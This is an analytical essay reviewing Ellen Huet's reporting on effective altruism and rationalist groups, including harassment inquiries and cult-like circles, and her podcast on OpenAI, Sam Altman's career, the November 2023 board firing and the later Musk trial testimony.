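Not everyone wanted an investigation. One LessWrong user compared the idea to asking the Democratic Party to look into internet rumours that its staff abused children. The user argued that an inquiry would make the rumours more credible, whatever it found. Another replied that those rumours came from hostile outsiders, whereas the women in the feature had joined the community because they believed in its ideals.

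CEA's study began in December 2022, before either TIME or Bloomberg published. Low and colleagues planned to use survey data, conference feedback and reports to the community health team, and were open to finding that things were "really bad" or that they were not. According to Nathan, the project included about 40 interviews. The team wrote a long internal document and sent recommendations to various EA organisations. It later apologised for not publishing a write-up on the forum, blaming "bureaucratic reasons". In 2026 Nathan could find no published results.

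Jason had argued from the start for an outside firm. He said that when a group of churches he attended found a sexual predator in one congregation, it hired independent investigators, gave everyone their contact details and promised in advance to publish the report, with redactions only to protect survivors and witnesses. An outside firm could also find out whether several women were accusing the same man, and could use the same definition of "EA" when counting the accused and when counting the community as a whole. Ivy worried that outsiders would not understand EA well enough to ask the right questions. She preferred Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement but separate from CEA. Jason thought the public would hardly see the difference between the two.

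Rethink Priorities ran a survey on harassment and gender at CEA's request. *Announcing surveys on community health, causes, and harassment* (2023) invited members to complete it by 1 January 2024, but neither organisation appears to have published the results. *Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports the companion survey on satisfaction with EA, which had 398 respondents, of whom 304 gave reasons for being dissatisfied. Of those 304, 3%, or about nine people, named harassment scandals as a very important reason, compared with 13% for FTX. A broader category, which included sexism, racism and a lack of diversity, was very important to 19% and mentioned by 38%, more than any other category.

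Moss and colleagues asked people what bothered them about EA, not whether anyone had harassed them. They also warned that people who had largely given up on EA were unlikely to respond. The harassment survey would have been far more useful here, though it too would have missed many people who had left.

The case for an outside inquiry looks stronger after *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (2026), an account by a former CEA employee. She wrote that a colleague had circulated a document containing speculation about her mental health and a sexualised description of her rape, which was unrelated to her work. Her account also covers two independent legal reviews and a settlement. titotal, who had replied to the defenders in 2023, called CEA's response far worse than anything at any organisation titotal had been part of. This is one case, but CEA also receives the community's complaints and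 held the data from its own study.

### Brennan's interviews with rationalist groups

Two years after the feature, Ozy Brennan returned to several of Huet's subjects in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), an article for the magazine Asterisk. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with small groups on the edge of the community, as well as people who knew its early history. The interviewees included Brennan's exes and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. These ties gave Brennan unusual access but made the reporting somewhat less detached. The evidence also overlaps with Huet's, since Taylor spoke to both writers and Dill appears in both articles.

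According to Brennan, the rationalist community has produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. The best known, the Zizians, have been linked to six violent deaths. Another was Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp led by Dill. At a third, Leverage Research, some staff came to believe in demons and fought one another with occult rituals.

Most of Brennan's interviewees said that the group's beliefs were the main cause of the trouble, whereas academics often treat a cult's beliefs as an excuse for the leader's control over its members. Several blamed consequentialism in particular, the view that an act is right if it has the best results. Dill convinced some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. On a consequentialist view, they should therefore spend any amount of time, money and emotional energy on curing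 him. These interviewees knew the group, and the reasoning they described is close to what Huet saw in the CFAR committee's praise for Dill.

The possibility of human extinction made such arguments more powerful. People who believed in it but lacked the skills to work on AI safety could join any project that promised to help, and the unlucky ones ended up in an abusive group. Brennan also blames factors that have little to do with AI. Members often lived, worked and dated within the group, had nowhere else to go, and spent hours at a time analysing one another's feelings. Groups with a practical task tended to do better. Brennan places CFAR among the healthier groups because it usually tested its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour and did not hold eight-hour "debugging" sessions, as Leverage did.

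Mike Blume's story is a useful check on Huet's argument. He was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined an early rationalist group house, and he told Brennan that he got out of bed because the future of the universe depended on it. He learned to program, recovered and now donates to AI safety and global health charities. He thought the stakes were as high as the members of Black Lotus did, so that belief alone can't explain what went wrong there. Brennan thinks the difference was that the people around Blume used his idealism to help him become independent.

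Brennan calls the wider community "remarkably functional" but does not try to measure how often its groups go wrong. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, "just more interestingly dysfunctional", because people would rather read about an abuser with an elaborate philosophy than one without.

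## The OpenAI podcast and the firing of Sam Altman

After reporting on people who feared advanced AI, Huet turned in June 2024 to a company trying to build it. The fifth season of Foundering, which she hosted as she had the season on WeWork, tells the story of OpenAI and examines its chief executive, Sam Altman, in five episodes. In the fourth, she repeats what she considers the key question of the series: "Should we trust this person?"

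Gura writes in *New Details About Sam Altman's Past and What They Mean for OpenAI* that Huet spent months talking to people who know Altman, including major investors, his mentors and his sister. Huet also went through almost two decades of his recorded interviews and speeches. Bloomberg colleagues who covered OpenAI explain much of the story, and some of the most damaging claims come from people she does not name.

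### Altman's early career

Huet's companion article, *Sam Altman Was Bending the World to His Will Long Before OpenAI* (2024), opens in 2005 with Altman, then almost unknown, talking his way into a meeting with an executive at a mobile phone brand. Altman was 19 when he founded Loopt, a start-up that used a phone's location to connect people with friends nearby. Loopt was in the first group of companies at Y Combinator, which gives start-ups money and advice. It never really worked, and he eventually sold it.

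Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, did much more for Altman's career than Loopt did. He praised Altman in essays that many founders read. When he had the chance to buy 4% of the payments company Stripe for $30,000, he gave Altman half the deal, which became one of Altman's best investments. In 2014 Graham chose Altman, then 28, to run Y Combinator. Graham has said he considered nobody else.

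The official description of *OpenAI Part 1* (2024) attributes Altman's rise to his close relationships with powerful people who lent him influence and money. Huet made the same argument to Marketplace in Jamali's *The making of Sam Altman* (2024), naming Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as later allies. But cultivating rich people is part of a founder's job, and being good at it is no reason to distrust Altman.

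In *Sam Altman Is Dangerous To Silicon Valley* (2024), the podcaster Ed Zitron praised Huet's reporting and called Altman "completely non-technical". Huet replied that the description was probably unfair. She said Altman was "incredibly smart" and had trained as an engineer, though his special skill was finding the right person to help him and making a deal.

### From nonprofit to capped profit

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its goal was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can. Altman and Musk raised money and recruited, while Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever ran the lab, at first from Brockman's apartment. Altman told a journalist that OpenAI's technology would be open source, so that anyone could use and change it.

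In *OpenAI Part2* (2024), Huet describes how the company retreated from this promise. OpenAI initially held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and in 2023 Altman asked an audience in Munich whether the company should open-source GPT-6, then told them it wouldn't. Huet quotes an email that Sutskever wrote within months of the founding. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Huet concludes that OpenAI had planned from the beginning to stop sharing its science. The email is good evidence of what Sutskever intended. Musk also received it and answered "Yup", which undercuts his later complaint that OpenAI broke a promise to be open.

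Musk tried to take over in 2017. By OpenAI's account, he wanted to be chief executive, own most of the company and move it under his car company, Tesla. He left in 2018, and Altman became chief executive. Huet says Musk had pledged almost a billion dollars, but he gave only $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Witnesses later backed up this part of Huet's story when Musk sued OpenAI. Altman testified that when the founders asked who would control OpenAI if Musk died, Musk suggested control might pass to his children, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (2026). Sutskever said Musk's push for a controlling stake "felt aggressive". Brockman recalled him saying that people "needed to know he was in charge", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).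 All three had reasons to prefer OpenAI's version, since Altman and Brockman were defendants and Sutskever still had a large financial stake in the company.

Altman could not raise enough in donations to pay for the computing power OpenAI needed, so in 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit company that could take investment and give shares to staff. The nonprofit kept control of the company. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, so if the stake would otherwise have paid $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $500 million. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful. Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year.

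The nonprofit's board had a duty to make sure that AGI benefited humanity, and no duty to make investors rich. Investors could not vote its members out. Altman had no shares in the company and served, as he often said, at the board's pleasure. A simple majority of directors could dismiss him.

### Anthropic and the fear of AI

*OpenAI Part 3* (2024) covers the first big split over safety. GPT-2's capabilities had alarmed Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research. In 2021 he and six colleagues left to start Anthropic, saying they wanted an organisation that took safety seriously from top to bottom. Huet takes their exit as a sign that they did not trust Altman to do the right thing. That is plausible, though in the clips she plays, Amodei talks about principles and doesn't mention Altman.

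ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and reached 100 million users in two months. Huet uses the excitement about it to return to the people who expected AI to destroy the world. Qiaochu Yuan, the former mathematics student from her 2023 feature, this time describes the appeal of that belief as a "very boyish desire to be a hero". The linguist Emily Bender argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as biased policing software, and also works as advertising, since a system that could destroy the world must be very powerful. But she thinks most people who worry about extinction are sincere.

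Huet is less sure about Altman. In 2015 he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he once told a reporter that he had stockpiled guns, gold and gas masks. After ChatGPT came out, he mostly predicted great upheaval but good results overall. Huet explains the industry's taste for disaster stories with a 2015 clip in which Altman says people overestimate dramatic dangers and underestimate slow ones. He was talking about nuclear power and coal, so the clip can't show why he or anyone else warned about AI.

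*OpenAI Part 4* (2024) contrasts Altman's support for a universal basic income, regular cash for everyone without conditions, with the poverty of his sister, Annie. She told Huet that her family's offers of help came with conditions, such as letting Altman see her bank statements. Their mother said the family had offered support for years but worried about enabling self-destructive behaviour. Huet admits the situation is messy. A person can favour a basic income for everyone and still disagree with his family about how to help a relative. In January 2025 Annie Altman sued her brother, alleging that he had sexually abused her when she was a child. He denied it, as did their mother and brothers.

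### Five days in November 2023

*OpenAI Part 5* (2024) begins with a research paper co-written in October 2023 by Helen Toner, an AI researcher who sat on OpenAI's board. The paper compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's more cautious approach. According to Huet's sources, Altman responded by lobbying other directors to remove Toner, and sometimes falsely told one director that another agreed with him. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Altman remembered the conversations very differently.

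Four of the board's six members, including Toner and Sutskever, secretly agreed to dismiss Altman, and they told him on a video call on Friday 17 November. They also removed Brockman, his closest ally, from the board, and Brockman resigned from the company that day. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice. The directors said publicly that Altman had been "not consistently candid" with them, but they gave no examples.

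By Saturday investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return. The directors appointed Mira Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her on Sunday with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's almost 800 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director who had voted to fire him, left the board.

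The capped-profit structure gave the directors legal control of OpenAI, so they could fire Altman. But they lacked the means to run the company without him, because it depended on researchers who could resign and on Microsoft's money and computers. Staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and some investors threatened to withdraw if he didn't return. Huet adds that it would have been hard for employees not to sign a letter that 95% of their colleagues had signed.

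The directors could have held out only if they were willing to lose the company. Sutskever later testified that executives told them OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit set up to protect humanity might well have to close its own business if that business became dangerous. But the directors had not told staff about any such danger, and Sutskever did not think it was time to close the business.

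### Huet's verdict on Altman

At the end of the season Huet concludes that "Sam is slippery", meaning that listeners cannot be sure he means what he says. Her main example is his repeated assurance that the board could fire him. When it did, he came back within five days and criticised how the directors had acted. Altman told an interviewer at Davos that he had accepted the decision and thought about returning only after some directors called him the next morning. He had never promised to stay away, but he had offered the board's power as a reason to trust OpenAI, and that reassurance was much weaker after November 2023.

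In another of Huet's examples, Altman had said people deserved as much time to question him as they wanted, yet when interviewers asked about Musk or the firing, he told them they were asking about the wrong things. Huet plays several of these exchanges, so listeners can judge for themselves. She also cites the actress Scarlett Johansson's complaint that a ChatGPT voice sounded like hers after she had refused to let OpenAI use her voice. Huet leaves out OpenAI's statement that it had hired a different actress and had not meant to imitate Johansson.

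She was more tentative about why Altman was fired, telling Zitron in June 2024 that there might not be "a very neat answer". In her interview with Jamali the following month, she said the failed attempt to remove Altman had left him with more control over the company.

### The review, the memo and the trial

As part of the deal to bring Altman back, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 the company published only a summary of the review, and Altman regained his board seat, as Platformer reported in *Sam Altman gets what he wants*. A colleague of Huet's says in the podcast that the review essentially cleared him of wrongdoing. The summary was a little less favourable. It attributed the firing to a loss of trust rather than worries about product safety or finances, and found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct did not require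 them to remove him. Outsiders can't check how the lawyers reached this conclusion because OpenAI kept the full report private.

Two books published in 2025 supplied some of the detail that Huet lacked. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal gives an example of the conduct the board complained about. According to a summary of her account in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told directors in winter 2022 that a safety board shared with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, but Toner learned that it had approved only one. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* also traces the case against Altman to two senior executives, Sutskever and Murati.

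Murati's role is the biggest addition to Huet's account, which introduces her only as the interim chief executive. Sutskever had sent Toner, McCauley and the fourth director, Adam D'Angelo, a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records him saying under oath in October 2025 that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. On the evening of the firing, Brockman posted a timeline of the calls that matches Huet's almost to the minute, but he added that Murati had known about the firing since the night before.

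Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person "and completely the opposite to another person". Yet she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors to justify firing him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She feared OpenAI would fall apart. Her testimony suggests that some of the employees who wanted Altman back may also have distrusted him.

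The testimony also gives a different order of events. Huet says Toner's paper "helped kick off all of this", although she presents it as part of a longer pattern. Toner testified that the decision started when Sutskever came to her with his concerns, and that there was "no one single cause". Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters. The quarrel over the paper probably made the directors act sooner, but they already had other complaints. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the directors.

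Sutskever confirmed Huet's reporting on the secrecy. He did not send Altman the memo because he thought Altman would "find a way to make" the directors' discussions "disappear". But parts of his testimony also help Altman. Sutskever found Toner's paper close to "obviously inappropriate" and said he had at one point supported removing her from the board, so Altman did have some support for that. He also said the firing was rushed because the directors were inexperienced. Reid Hoffman, a former director, makes a similar criticism in the podcast, and Huet answers that some of the directors had served on other boards.

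The memo is also weaker evidence than its length suggests. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked many of Murati's claims with the people they concerned, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". For instance, he had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, which Murati had told him after hearing it from another executive. Huet reports a similar account from an unnamed source, who said that Graham had lost confidence in Altman and flew in from Britain to ask him to step down. But a week before the podcast began, Graham had said publicly that Y Combinator only asked Altman to choose between his two jobs and would have been happy for him to stay.

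Huet guessed that Sutskever changed sides because he gave in to pressure or saw that he was losing. At the trial he said he had signed the letter to save the company. In his deposition he denied worrying about losing his shares, which he valued in 2026 at about $7 billion. He also described talks during the crisis about a merger with Anthropic, which Huet does not mention. According to the Marketing AI Institute, another director disputed his recollection that colleagues had supported a merger.

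Altman testified in May 2026 that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and had not tried to deceive the board. He attributed the dispute partly to "misunderstandings", ABC7 News reported. Several people who worked closely with him have now contradicted him under oath, which gives Huet's account of the directors' distrust much stronger support than it had in 2024. Their accounts are not fully independent, though, because Sutskever relied heavily on Murati.

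On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. The jurors did not rule on his argument that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* explained. Musk had also wanted the court to undo the restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025, which removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still governs the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and Bret Taylor chairs both boards.
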